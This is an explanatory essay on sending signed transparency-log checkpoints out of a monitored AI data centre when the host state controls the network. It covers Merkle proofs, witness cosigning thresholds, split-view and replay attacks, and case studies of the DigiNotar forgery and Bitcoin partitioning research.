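# Getting log checkpoints out when the monitored state controls the network

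## What a checkpoint is and what control of the network allows

A tamper-evident log is a list of records that its keeper can add to but cannot alter without leaving evidence. Web browsers use such logs to expose forged website certificates, and the Go programming language uses one to expose altered software. A checkpoint is a short signed statement of a log's size and root hash (a 32-byte fingerprint of its whole contents) at one moment. Anyone who keeps the checkpoint can later test whether the log still contains everything it did at that moment.

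An international agreement to limit AI development could use the same technique. Each data centre would log how it uses its chips and send checkpoints to observers abroad, while the log itself, which might contain commercial or military secrets, would stay in the country. The weak point is the route, because the monitored state also runs or regulates the networks that the checkpoints have to cross. No such agreement is in force, and most knowledge of the problem comes from cryptography, nuclear monitoring, diplomacy, satellite communication and data law.

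Suppose a logging device inside one such data centre writes the entries and signs a checkpoint every hour. The host state is the state where the data centre is located, and it controls the networks around it. The monitoring side, which is the other parties to the agreement or an agency acting for them, needs to see the checkpoints.

### Hashes, the Merkle tree and two proofs

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one character gives a completely different output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share an output, so 32 bytes are enough to identify a file of any size.

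A Merkle tree does the same for a list that keeps growing. Suppose the logging device writes entries at 9, 10, 11 and 12 o'clock. It hashes the four entries separately to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It joins *a* to *b* and hashes the pair to get *g*, then does the same with *c* and *d* to get *h*. Finally, it hashes *g* and *h* together to get the root hash. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains that altering one record changes its hash and every hash computed from it, so the altered log has a different root.

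The general rule, which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set down for web certificates, covers lists of any length. For *n* entries, with *n* greater than 1, take *k*, the largest power of two smaller than *n*, and compute:

root(all *n* entries) = H(0x01, root(first *k* entries), root(remaining *n* − *k* entries))

The root of a log with a single entry is H(0x00, entry). The leading byte is 0x00 for an entry and 0x01 for a pair, so nobody can present a joined pair of hashes as an entry. At 11 o'clock the log has three entries, so *k* is 2 and the root is the hash of *g* and *c*.

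Suppose an inspector has a copy of the 10 o'clock entry and wants to check whether the log contains it. She hashes the entry to get *b*. The device gives her *a* and *h*. She computes *g* from *a* and *b*, then the root from *g* and *h*, and compares it with the root in the noon checkpoint. This is an inclusion proof, and it works without showing her any other entry.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only been added to between two checkpoints. The monitoring side holds the 11 o'clock root and has just received the noon one. The device supplies *g*, *c* and *d*. Hashing *g* with *c* must reproduce the old root, and hashing *g* with the hash of *c* and *d* must reproduce the new one. Both calculations use the same *g* and *c*, so the first three entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. The proof stays small as the log grows, needing at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes for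 *n* entries. For twenty million entries, that is at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

A changed record can be detected only if somebody has kept the old root. An operator who can recompute the whole tree can change any record and produce a matching root, and a visitor seeing the log for the first time has no earlier root to compare it with. So each checkpoint has to get out of the host state's reach, preferably soon after the device signs it.

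### What a checkpoint looks like, and how big it is

The Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP), which publishes open specifications for cryptographic software, has a plain-text format for checkpoints. Its example, with one cosignature attached, has six lines, shown here with the long strings cut short:

| Line | Text | Bytes, with line break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | example.com/behind-the-sofa | 28 |
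| 2 | 20852163 | 9 |
| 3 | CsUYapGG… (44 characters) | 45 |
| 4 | (blank) | 1 |
| 5 | a dash, the log's name again, then Az3grlgt… (92 characters) | 125 |
| 6 | a dash, witness.example.com/w1, then jWbPPwAA… (104 characters) | 132 |

*Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a C2SP document, defines the checkpoint format. The first line names the log, the second gives the number of entries, and the third gives the root hash in printable characters. The log's signature follows a blank line. The last line is a cosignature from a witness, an independent party that signs each new checkpoint after checking that it extends the last one the witness saw.

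The three lines of text take 82 bytes, the blank line 1 and the log's signature line 125, so the checkpoint alone is 208 bytes. The cosignature adds 132, for a total of 340. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* reproduces a 187-byte checkpoint from a working service, which is smaller because that log has a shorter name and only two entries. If the sender and receiver already know which log is meant, the sender can save space by sending only the log's size, the root hash and the signature, which fit into 104 bytes of raw binary.

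Those figures assume Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme that a large quantum computer could break. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the companion C2SP document, now recommends the quantum-resistant scheme ML-DSA-44 for new systems. Its signatures are 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519.

| Checkpoint, with names as in the example | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Log's signature only | 208 bytes | 3,360 bytes |
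| With one cosignature | 340 bytes | 6,632 bytes |
| With three cosignatures | 604 bytes | 13,176 bytes |

Sending the smallest version every hour for a year would take about 1.8 megabytes, and sending the largest would take about 115. An ordinary internet connection could easily carry either. The choice of scheme starts to matter on channels that carry only a few hundred bytes per message.

### What the host state can do to the traffic

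Internet engineers assume the worst about networks as a matter of routine. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, describe the standard assumption: an attacker can read every packet and can remove, change or inject packets undetectably, while the computers at the two ends remain sound. For most users that is a precaution. A state that licenses the carriers on its territory comes close to having those powers in fact. Applied to the hourly checkpoints, they let it do the following:

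- block checkpoints, permanently or only in the hours that matter;
- delay them, and blame congestion or a damaged cable;
- replay an old checkpoint in place of the current one;
- show outsiders a second log, with its own entries, its own roots and proofs that all work.

The state can also try to alter a checkpoint in transit, for instance by substituting a different root hash, but the signature stops this because nobody without the private key can sign the changed text. A signature can't prevent blocking or delay. It can't prevent replay either, because the 9 a.m. checkpoint still has a valid signature at 3 p.m. Whether it prevents the state from presenting a second log depends on who has the key.

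An attacker can replay old checkpoints because the three mandatory lines of a checkpoint contain no date. Sigsum (2021), a project that builds such logs for digital signatures, describes this in its design notes as a slow-down attack. The attacker controls whoever supplies checkpoints to a monitor (someone who reads the log looking for suspicious entries). Suppose witnesses have cosigned six checkpoints, *a* to *f*. Each time the monitor asks for the latest, the attacker sends the checkpoint the monitor already has, or occasionally the next one. The monitor ends up with *a*, *b* and *c*, which are all genuine and consistent with one another, and finds the incriminating entry weeks late or never. Nobody can prove misconduct afterwards, because neither the log nor the witnesses did anything wrong. Replay is easy to overlook, as Valsorda did in 2025. The first version of the key server had no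 freshness check for monitors, and the fix took 15 lines of code that read the timestamps on witness cosignatures.

The participants in the Sigsum notes disagreed about the remedy. Martin Hutchinson preferred to leave freshness to each log's published policy, since one log may issue a checkpoint every six hours while a rarely used log may have a legitimate checkpoint that is a year old. Rasmus Dahlberg wanted witnesses to check a timestamp because, without a check, readers would have to trust the log operator's date. The notes acknowledge that even when the date has been checked, someone who later reads the signed statement cannot tell whether the signer really signed it on that day.

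For the data centre, the agreement could set a fixed schedule so that the monitoring side can notice missing checkpoints. If the device must sign a dated checkpoint every hour, even when there are no new entries, then a checkpoint is missing whenever the latest one received is more than an hour or two old. The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, similarly requires that a computer become aware of an "indefinite freeze attack", in which it keeps receiving the same outdated information. A schedule can give the monitoring side little more than that awareness. It would know within hours that something was wrong, but from abroad it could not tell a cut cable from a deliberate block.

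The second log is a different threat because nothing appears to be missing. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) points out that if each client talks only to the log's operator, the operator can keep a separate version of the log for each client and run every operation on each version honestly, so that every inclusion and consistency proof checks out. Showing inconsistent versions of one log to different audiences is called a split view. The audiences can expose it by comparing the checkpoints they received. Two signed checkpoints with the same size but different roots are proof of cheating that anyone can verify, and the operator cannot disown the signatures.

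A split view therefore lasts only while its audiences cannot compare what they have seen. A state that controls the network can prevent the comparison by cutting, filtering or delaying traffic, which is called a partition attack. Witnesses are meant to make the comparison routine, and a cautious client insists on cosignatures from several of them. But as one contributor to the Sigsum mailing list noted, a cosignature means only that the witness has not seen a split view, not that none exists. A witness's first cosignature on a log is weaker still, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare. Another post on the list explains that if two groups rely on entirely separate sets of witnesses, the log can show each set a different tree and no one will notice. A host state would create this situation if it could steer people at home to domestic witnesses and observers abroad to foreign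 ones. C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* still lists protection against partition, by a split tree or a stale view, as an unfinished item.

### Who holds the signing key

Rescorla and Korver also make the standard assumption that the computers at both ends are uncompromised, and they warn that protection becomes extraordinarily difficult if either one is compromised. In the data centre, protection depends on the signing key.

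Suppose first that the host state holds the signing key, directly or through a company that has to obey it. It can then sign two different logs. Suppose an inspector in the machine room saw the chips running a large training job at 10 o'clock. The host state can show her a log that records the job and send the monitoring side abroad a log in which the chips were idle. Both logs have valid signatures, so the deception will be exposed only if someone compares them in a way the host state cannot prevent. Checkpoints still help, because once the 10 o'clock checkpoint is abroad, the host state can no longer rewrite that hour to fit what an inspector discovers in the afternoon. But it can still rewrite any period whose checkpoint it has held back, so an eight-hour outage leaves eight hours of history open to revision.

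Suppose instead that the signing key sits inside a device that the monitoring side trusts, such as a sealed unit that it built and that nobody can open without leaving traces. The host state can no longer sign anything, so a second log fails the first check that outsiders make. The state can only silence the device or delay its messages, for example by replaying old ones. Outages also do less damage, because the device keeps recording while the line is down. The first checkpoint to get through covers everything written in the meantime, and a consistency proof shows that the log extends the one covered by the last checkpoint that arrived. The monitoring side receives the full record late, unless the host state unplugs or destroys the device before the line comes back. It is a large assumption that the state will not do this, and another that a sealed box can keep its key from a government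 that possesses it for years, and checkpoints cannot establish either.

### Why messages coming in matter too

It is tempting to see the whole problem as one of getting 208 bytes across a border, but the device also has to receive.

Cosigning is the clearest example of why a log needs to receive replies as well as send checkpoints. In the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log sends a witness its new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that the witness cosigned, and a consistency proof between the two. If that size does not match the witness's record, the witness refuses and returns the size it has recorded. If all the checks pass, it stores the new checkpoint and returns a cosignature. A device that can send but not receive never learns which of its checkpoints arrived, so it does not know where the next proof should start. It also never has a cosignature to show an on-site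 inspector. Witnesses could still give their cosignatures to the monitoring side abroad, but people inside the country would have no assurance that they were seeing the same log. A host state could therefore break the arrangement by dropping the replies, even while letting every checkpoint out and citing that record in its defense.

Challenges also have to reach the logger. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* assumes an untrusted logger, which auditors check by challenging it to prove that a given event is still in the log or that the current log is consistent with an earlier version. If the challenges don't get through, the logger never has to answer them. Incoming messages can also show that a checkpoint is fresh without relying on a clock. If the monitoring side sends a random number and the device signs it together with its next checkpoint, that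 checkpoint cannot be older than the number.

Over the years, the device will need to receive the public keys of new witnesses and, eventually, an order to retire its own key, because of a suspected theft or a move to quantum-resistant signatures. If the host state has stolen the key, it has a strong reason to block that order. The monitoring side must also learn the device's new public key by a route that the host state cannot tamper with, because a host state that substitutes its own key moves from the second situation to the first.

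### Consistent is not the same as true

Even if every message got through in both directions, the monitoring side would know only that everyone sees the same log and that the log only grows. The certificate logs on which this scheme is modelled have the same limit. Laurie and colleagues write that these logs do not themselves detect wrongly issued certificates and depend on domain owners to look for them. Witnesses do not help with this, because they never examine the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of device software, where a witness could not tell whether the software was legitimate. If the data centre runs a forbidden training job on chips that the logging device cannot monitor, the device will still record "idle", sign a valid checkpoint on the hour, and collect a cosignature from every witness it can reach.

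## Two recorded partition attacks: forged certificates in Iran and delayed blocks in Bitcoin

In the summer of 2011, somebody used a forged certificate to impersonate Google to internet users in Iran. Dutch investigators later reconstructed the attack from server logs. The second case is a set of experiments between 2015 and 2017, in which computer scientists attacked their own machines to measure how well an attacker could isolate or slow down the computers that run Bitcoin. The experiments showed that an attacker needs few resources to give victims an outdated view.

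### How users in Iran came to accept a forged Google certificate

When a browser connects to Google, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to google.com. Companies called certificate authorities sign these certificates. Browsers trusted dozens of these companies directly and hundreds more indirectly, and any one of them could issue a certificate for any website (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015, *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*). An attacker who wanted a certificate for Google could therefore break into whichever company had the worst defences.

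The victim was DigiNotar, a Dutch company that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. The fullest account is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's final report to the Dutch interior ministry. The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the signing servers on 1 July, and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. The investigators listed 531 forgeries under 53 names, including Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA. They warned that there could be more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which were stored on the signing servers themselves.

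DigiNotar kept its private keys in a separate hardware module, which staff activated with smartcards. While a key was active, the intruder could use a server they controlled to make the module sign anything, without extracting the key. A similar attack could work against a sealed logging device in a data centre, because a host state that can choose what goes into the device may not need its key.

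DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, when a routine test found certificates that were not in its office records. It revoked the forgeries it knew about and by the end of the month believed the matter was closed. But it had missed one certificate, valid for every Google subdomain, whose serial number was only in a deleted file.

A forged certificate does nothing until traffic goes to the forger's server instead of the real one. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely redirected the traffic by DNS cache poisoning. DNS translates names such as google.com into numerical addresses, and local DNS servers remember the answers for a while. If an attacker floods such a server with forged answers, it may store one and send its users to the wrong machine until the entry expires. This would explain why the traffic repeatedly rose and then suddenly dropped, and why the attack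 caught about 6,000 addresses outside Iran, mostly belonging to proxies and virtual private networks. Their encrypted tunnels should have protected traffic from interception equipment on an Iranian line, but the users' computers could still have looked up names on a local server.

The investigators could not determine the method without knowing more about Iran's networks. Several traces led them to an intruder in Iran, but their public report does not attribute the attack to the government. The attacker probably used cache poisoning, which doesn't require control of a country's networks, and a state that licenses the carriers would have had simpler means.

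### Who could see the forgery

The size of the attack is known because browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server returned "good" 654,313 times for the forged Google certificate, to 298,140 different internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. The number of people affected could be higher or lower than the number of addresses, since many users can share one address, one user can have several, and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 never sent the query.

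Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011) and *Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, both give a figure of about two months, which is roughly the time from the certificate's forgery to its discovery. The server logs show the first queries at the end of July and the mass attack between 4 and 29 August.

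During those weeks, anyone who opened Gmail in Amsterdam or California received the genuine certificate. Google could have tested its site from outside Iran every minute and found nothing wrong, because the attacker showed the forgery only to users whose traffic had been diverted. Queries about the forged certificate did reach DigiNotar, however, and each contained a serial number that matched nothing in the company's records. The server replied "good", as the standard then prescribed for unknown numbers, and nobody looked at the queries. One lesson in *Black Tulip* is that certificate authorities should check such queries for unknown serial numbers.

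An extra check in Google's Chrome browser exposed the fraud. Chrome had a built-in list of the few authorities allowed to certify Google's sites, a technique called pinning, and DigiNotar was not on it. On 28 August a customer of the Iranian provider ParsOnline posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening.

For this to work, the list had to reach the user's computer before the attack, and the user needed a way to tell somebody outside. Neither was guaranteed. In comments on Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), readers complained that American export rules kept them from downloading Chrome in Iran, and one reported that Iran had started filtering the blog. Syta and colleagues add that an attacker who controls a user's connection can block every outside service that might expose a forgery, for as long as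 the user stays on that connection. They propose attaching witnesses' cosignatures to the statement itself so that the user can check them offline.

Once the certificate was public, DigiNotar could not dispute its own signature. The Dutch government and most browser makers had stopped trusting the company by 3 September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. But the signature proved only which key had signed, so DigiNotar could truthfully blame an intruder. A host state caught with two versions of a log could make the same claim, even if it were false.

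### Cutting Bitcoin in two

Thousands of computers called nodes store copies of Bitcoin's ledger. About every ten minutes, a participant called a miner adds a block of transactions. Each block contains the hash of the previous block and a proof that the miner did a large amount of computation. If there are two conflicting versions of this chain of blocks, nodes accept the one that took more computation to produce. Bitcoin has no central server, so a node gets new blocks only from the nodes it is connected to.

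Heilman, Kendler and colleagues (2015), in *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin’s Peer-to-Peer Network*, studied an attacker who takes over all those connections, so that the node receives only what the attacker sends. *Attacking Bitcoin* (2022) explains that an eclipsed node still rejects any invalid block, but it cannot see the rest of the network and may accept an alternative branch of the chain. A shopkeeper relying on such a node could hand over goods for a payment that the rest of the network never records. The 2015 paper also proposed countermeasures that make the attack harder while leaving the network open to anyone. The basic structure stayed much the same, and four years later Heilman (2019), in *Bitcoin network partitioning & network-level privacy attacks*, still described a node that opens eight connections of its own and accepts up to 116 from others.

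An attacker who controls the routes can isolate a victim without becoming its neighbour, as an eclipse attacker must. Apostolaki, Zohar and Vanbever measured this kind of attack in *Hijacking Bitcoin* (2016). The separate networks that make up the internet tell one another which blocks of addresses, called prefixes, they can reach. The routing protocol does not check whether these announcements are true, and when two overlap, routers choose the one for the smaller block. In a hijack, a network falsely announces the two halves of another network's block and so attracts all the traffic meant for that block.

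The researchers tested the hijack on six of their own nodes. They announced the nodes' addresses from Amsterdam, then announced a smaller address block containing the same addresses from Cornell University, and repeated this 30 times. More than half the connections had moved to the false route after 20 seconds, and all of them had moved within 90 seconds. Using a map of the network in November 2015, the researchers calculated that hijacking 39 prefixes could isolate a group of nodes with 47% of Bitcoin's mining power.

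Such a partition leaks easily. Hijacking cannot divert traffic that stays inside one network, and mining pools, in which miners combine their computers, may have private links that the attacker can't recognise. The attacker therefore has to watch for isolated nodes that announce blocks mined outside, and cut them off from the rest. Even a small leak can undermine the attack. Apostolaki and colleagues split a test network of 1,050 nodes into two halves and then let them reconnect. After ten hours only half of the original links between them had returned, but the rate of discarded blocks was back to normal when 1% of all connections crossed the divide.

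Hijacks were also common enough to help an attacker go unnoticed. The researchers found at least 100,000 a month between October 2015 and March 2016, counting any unexpected change in the network announcing a prefix as a hijack. In November 2015, these hijacks diverted traffic for 447 Bitcoin nodes, about 8% of the network, though some of the hijackers may have had other targets.

### Delaying blocks without breaking the connection

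Cutting a node off is conspicuous. Delaying its blocks is much less so, and the attacker needs only some of its connections.

In the software that Apostolaki and colleagues tested, a node asked a single neighbour for each new block and waited 20 minutes before trying another. Suppose the node asks for block 42. An attacker on the route changes the request to one for block 30, and the neighbour sends that old block. Shortly before the 20 minutes are up, the attacker changes another of the node's requests to one for block 42. The block arrives, the connection stays open, and neither computer records an error.

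The researchers ran this attack against one of their own nodes for about 200 hours at each setting and compared it with an undisturbed node. They also calculated how many Bitcoin nodes could have that share of their connections intercepted by a network other than their own provider.

| Connections intercepted | Time the victim was behind | Nodes exposed to such a network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 68% |
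| 80% | 81% | 39% |
| 100% | 85% | 22% |

Delaying all of Bitcoin was much harder. In a simulation, all the networks in the United States acting together raised the share of discarded blocks from about 1% to 24%. All the networks in China, or all those in Germany, raised it to less than 5%. The difference came from mining pools that connect through several providers. If each pool had used one provider, the Chinese networks would have raised the share to 34%, compared with only 1.4% if each had used three.

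Encryption would stop an attacker from rewriting requests, but not from dropping them. The percentages in the table apply to the Bitcoin software of 2016, with its 20-minute wait, and are not estimates for today's network.

### Relay networks and blocks from space

Miners had begun to use relay networks, dedicated servers that pass new blocks around quickly. Apostolaki and colleagues found that private links between pools could bridge a partition but public relays could not. An attacker can look up a public relay's address and hijack the route to it along with the other routes.

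A satellite broadcast lets the receiver avoid those routes. In August 2017 the company Blockstream began sending the Bitcoin ledger from three satellites covering parts of four continents. Its launch announcement, carried by FF News, presented the service as an extra layer of reliability if the network is partitioned. Reception was free, but the user needed a computer, a satellite dish and a USB radio receiver, according to the World Economic Forum's *Bitcoin now comes from space. Welcome to the future* (2017). By 2019, according to the talk *Bitcoin satellite network*, Blockstream was leasing capacity on four satellites and retransmitting blocks four times every 24 hours. Because the receiver sends nothing, nobody can tell who is listening. Unless someone jams the signal, a node that gets blocks by satellite can detect that its peers on the ground are behind.

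The broadcast only runs one way, though. *Proposal for Decentralized Satellite-Based Bitcoin Nodes*, a post on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, objects that users can receive but cannot send transactions, and that everybody depends on one company. This is mostly the wrong direction for the data centre, which has to get checkpoints out. But the monitoring side could broadcast back the latest checkpoint it has received, with the cosignatures, and an inspector in the host state could compare it with the one on the logging device's screen.

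In a more recent case, even a severe shutdown may not have stopped all network activity. Iran's internet traffic stayed below 1% of earlier levels for much of the shutdown that began on 28 February 2026. Yet EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity there rose from about 20% of its usual level to more than 75% by the end. The data cannot show whether ordinary households could reliably reach their wallets. Also, unlike people, who can look for a connection that still works, a logging device has only the connections its installers gave it.

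### One log in one country

The forged certificate was still proof of the attack after the attack ended. Two conflicting checkpoints from the data centre would be the same kind of evidence, and the conflict could be discovered as soon as an inspector left the country with one. A delayed checkpoint is genuine when it arrives and contradicts no other checkpoint, so the most anyone can prove is that it was late.

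Bitcoin nodes have particular trouble detecting a delay because blocks arrive at random intervals. With an average gap of ten minutes, roughly one gap in seven lasts longer than 20 minutes even when nobody interferes (*e*⁻² ≈ 0.135). Data centre checkpoints sent on an hourly schedule don't have this problem, although the host state can still blame a late one on a fault.

Pinning would also work well for monitoring. Browser makers cannot build in a key for every website, but the monitoring side needs only one public key per monitored site, for the logging device there, and can record it before installation. It could then detect a host state that substituted its own key. Pinning would not help if the state could use the device's real key, just as Chrome would have accepted a forged certificate from one of the authorities on its list.

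Bitcoin's rule for choosing between two chains does not work for these logs, because building a false chain takes a lot of computation, while a host state with the signing key can produce a second log with almost none. Mining pools protect themselves by using several providers, but that does not help a data centre if the host state licenses all of them. Even if the data centre rented a line from every carrier in the country, one order could cut them all off. It needs at least one route that such an order cannot block, even if that route is slow.

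## Witness signatures when the network is hostile

Syta and colleagues designed CoSi, a collective signing protocol, for people, such as the Google users in Iran, whose internet connection an attacker can interfere with. A monitored data centre is a harder case because the party that controls the hostile network also produces the evidence.

### How CoSi combines thousands of signatures

An authority, such as a company that issues certificates, publishes a list of witnesses and their public keys along with its own key, and the user's browser stores the list. Before issuing a statement, the authority sends it to the witnesses. They make whatever quick checks they can, for example that the date is about right or that a log record follows the previous one, and then sign. The authority attaches their signatures to the statement, and the browser checks them against the stored keys without contacting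 anyone.

Separate signatures would become bulky with thousands of witnesses, so CoSi merges them into one. It uses Schnorr signatures, which rely on a group with a generator *G* where nobody knows a practical way to recover a number *x* from *G*^*x*. Each witness has a secret number *x* and a public key *X* = *G*^*x*. A signing round has four steps:

1. The authority announces the round.
2. Each witness picks a new random number *v* and sends back *G*^*v*. The authority multiplies these values together to get *V*.
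3. The authority hashes *V* with the statement to get a challenge *c*, and sends *c* and the statement to the witnesses.
4. Each witness returns *r* = *v* − *cx*. The authority adds up the answers to get *R*.

The signature is the pair (*c*, *R*). To check it, the browser multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get *P* and computes *G*^*R* · *P*^*c*. For a valid signature, the secret keys cancel out and leave *V*, so hashing the result with the statement gives *c* again. If a witness was absent, the authority records this in the signature and the browser leaves that witness's key out of *P*.

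The messages travel down and back up a tree, and each witness combines the answers from the witnesses below it. The combined signature takes less than 100 bytes when nearly everyone signs, and at worst about 64 bytes plus one bit per witness. For 8,192 witnesses, the worst case is about 1,100 bytes, compared with 524,288 bytes for separate Ed25519 signatures.

Syta and colleagues tested CoSi with up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 machines, adding a 200-millisecond round-trip delay between any two witnesses. With 8,192 witnesses, a round took slightly over two seconds on average and always under three. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The test shows that CoSi is fast enough for an hourly checkpoint, but it did not include attacks on the network.

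"Keeping Authorities 'Honest or Bust' with Decentralized Witness Cosigning" describes CoSi as the first transparency mechanism to work against an attacker who controls the victim's internet access, the authority's secret key and several witnesses' keys. If at most *f* witnesses are corrupt, at least one honest witness has signed any statement with *f* + 1 signatures and can publish it. This exposes a forgery, but different honest witnesses could still sign two conflicting histories. To prevent that, clients must demand 2*f* + 1 signatures from a group of at least 3*f* + 1 witnesses.

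The design also assumes that the authority and the witnesses can usually reach one another, and that the authority wants its statements witnessed. A host state can break both assumptions. It could let a witness's message through in step 2 and drop the witness's answer in step 4. The challenge already depends on the missing witness by then, so the round has to start again, and the state can do the same thing again. Syta and colleagues describe two repairs, either adding Merkle proofs for the missing contributions or switching to BLS, a signature scheme that needs only one round trip. They also suggest that an authority cut off from most of its witnesses might do better to stop signing. But a logging device should keep signing, because the monitoring side will want its record of the outage.

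### The witnesses running today

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* is simpler. The log contacts each witness separately and collects separate cosignatures, so one lost reply does not affect the others. A witness needs to remember only the latest checkpoint it has signed for each log, but it has to check and save a new one as a single operation. Otherwise, if the 11 o'clock and noon checkpoints arrive together, both could pass the check, and the witness could save noon first and then overwrite it with 11 o'clock. The log could then get a signature on a different noon checkpoint.

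Every cosignature must include the time the witness made it. Sigsum's *checkpoint format summary* (2021) had noted that the basic witnessing format lacked a freshness check, and the timestamp makes up for that.

Logs can join the public Witness Network by submitting a few lines to a shared list that the witnesses load automatically. Valsorda added a key server to it, chose three witnesses and required cosignatures from two of them, which delayed each checkpoint by less than a second.

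Most of these public witnesses are still for testing. Google runs a development witness, which it warns people not to rely on for any reason, and a more stable staging witness. Its production witness was still in preparation in April 2026. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a staging witness and a testing witness, with support for the testing one until December 2029. Geomys, Valsorda's software maintenance company, also runs a staging witness. *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs and says that nobody will be paged during an outage. Sigsum, by contrast, has a built-in policy from 2025 that uses production logs and witnesses. Companies that run web certificate logs may add more witnesses, since *Sunlight v0.5.0, and a recruitment drive* announces an experimental witness inside the log software Sunlight.

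Transparency.dev reports 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small purpose-built computers held by trusted custodians, but a single team at Google is responsible for all of them. If that team made a mistake or gave in to pressure, all 15 could fail together, so a cautious client should count them as one witness.

The parties to a treaty could reuse the software, but they should run the witnesses themselves. Witnesses reject logs that are not on their lists, and volunteers who witness logs of software releases have not agreed to do the same for rival governments.

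### How many cosignatures are enough

Suppose the agreement names *n* witnesses, *m* of them honest, and everyone accepts a checkpoint only if at least *k* of the *n* have cosigned it. In a post on the Sigsum mailing list, Niels Möller worked out which values of *k* are safe.

An attacker with two versions of a log can get the *n* − *m* dishonest witnesses to sign both. An honest witness will sign only one, so the attacker does best by showing each version to half of the honest witnesses. Each version then collects *n* − *m* dishonest signatures and about *m*/2 honest ones, which add up to *n* − *m*/2. The split view fails only if

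*k* > *n* − *m*/2

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign anything. The log keeps running only if the honest witnesses can reach the threshold by themselves:

*k* ≤ *m*

Suppose a log has ten witnesses, seven of them honest. The attacker shows one version of the log to four honest witnesses and another to the other three, and the three dishonest witnesses sign both, so the versions get seven and six signatures. If the threshold *k* is 6, both versions pass and the split view succeeds. If *k* is 7, only one passes, and the seven honest witnesses are enough to keep the log running. Raising *k* to 8 would also prevent the split view, but the dishonest witnesses could then stop the log by refusing to sign.

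A threshold that meets both conditions exists only if more than two-thirds of the witnesses are honest. Tolerating one dishonest witness therefore requires at least four witnesses in total. Möller warns that a majority is not enough, because even two dishonest witnesses can produce a split view under a five-of-eight rule.

Valsorda's rule of two out of three keeps the key server running when one witness is down. But one dishonest witness could sign both versions of the log, and each version would then need a signature from only one of the other two witnesses. Geomys runs both the key server and one of its three witnesses, so if Geomys were the attacker, it would already have the dishonest witness it needed. That may be acceptable for a demonstration, but a data centre's log should not count a witness run by the host state towards its safety margin.

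The two audiences can use different thresholds. If one demands *a* cosignatures and the other demands *b*, a split view fails when *a* + *b* is greater than 2*n* − *m*. In Valsorda's example, clients accept three cosignatures out of ten, so monitors need at least eight. Because 3 + 8 is more than ten, a version accepted by clients and a version accepted by monitors must share a signer. That signer could be dishonest, so this arrangement works only if all ten witnesses are honest.

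CoSi's clients can also set rules by group, such as requiring a minimum number of signatures from each of several world regions. Treaty partners might like such a rule because no bloc could then certify a log alone. It would also give each required bloc a veto, so the rule should never require signatures from a group made up of the host state and its allies.

### What blocking achieves

Now let the host state decide which witnesses the logging device can reach. The derivation did not depend on how fast messages travel or on which ones arrive, so blocking cannot help a second version of the log past the threshold. It can only keep the real checkpoints below it. With ten witnesses, the choice of *k* has these effects:

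| Cosignatures required | Most dishonest witnesses that still cannot create a split view | Honest witnesses to block to stop all checkpoints, if all ten are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

A higher threshold makes lying harder but also makes the log easier to silence. For a state that controls every cable, the last column hardly matters, since blocking ten addresses is no more work than blocking one. The monitoring side may as well choose a threshold that is safe against split views and accept that the state can stop the checkpoints at any time. It would then face missing checkpoints, which are obvious on an hourly schedule, rather than false ones that look valid.

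The device can prevent the host state from blocking only some witnesses. Anyone can submit a checkpoint to a witness, as long as the log has signed it. The device could therefore send one copy, with a consistency proof, to the monitoring side, which would pass it on to the witnesses abroad. After a year of hourly entries, the proof would take at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. The state would have to let the whole package through or block it, and could not blame a missing checkpoint on a few unreliable witnesses.

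Outside tests would help assess the other excuse, that the witnesses were down. Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* describes a service that sends a witness a test checkpoint and checks that a fresh, valid signature comes back. If all ten witnesses pass the test at noon but the data centre's noon checkpoint is missing, the fault lies with the device or the path out of the country, though the test cannot show whether anyone caused it on purpose.

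### When every witness approves the wrong log

CoSi protects an isolated client that receives statements. The evidence is produced outside, where honest witnesses can see it, so the client only has to check the signature. But a data centre produces its evidence internally, so the witnesses know only what comes out.

Suppose the host state has the signing key and keeps two logs. One records a forbidden training job, and the other falsely shows only idle chips. The state sends the witnesses checkpoints only from the false log. All ten witnesses are honest, but they sign because they have never seen the other log and the false one grows as it should. The monitoring side could therefore require all ten signatures and still be deceived.

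The threshold rule still holds here, because it covers only audiences that check cosignatures, and nobody in the machine room has checked them. If the state then asked the witnesses to sign the true noon checkpoint, they would refuse because they have already signed a different checkpoint for noon. The true log therefore has no cosignatures, and a person standing next to the device can notice that they are missing.

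### The round trip

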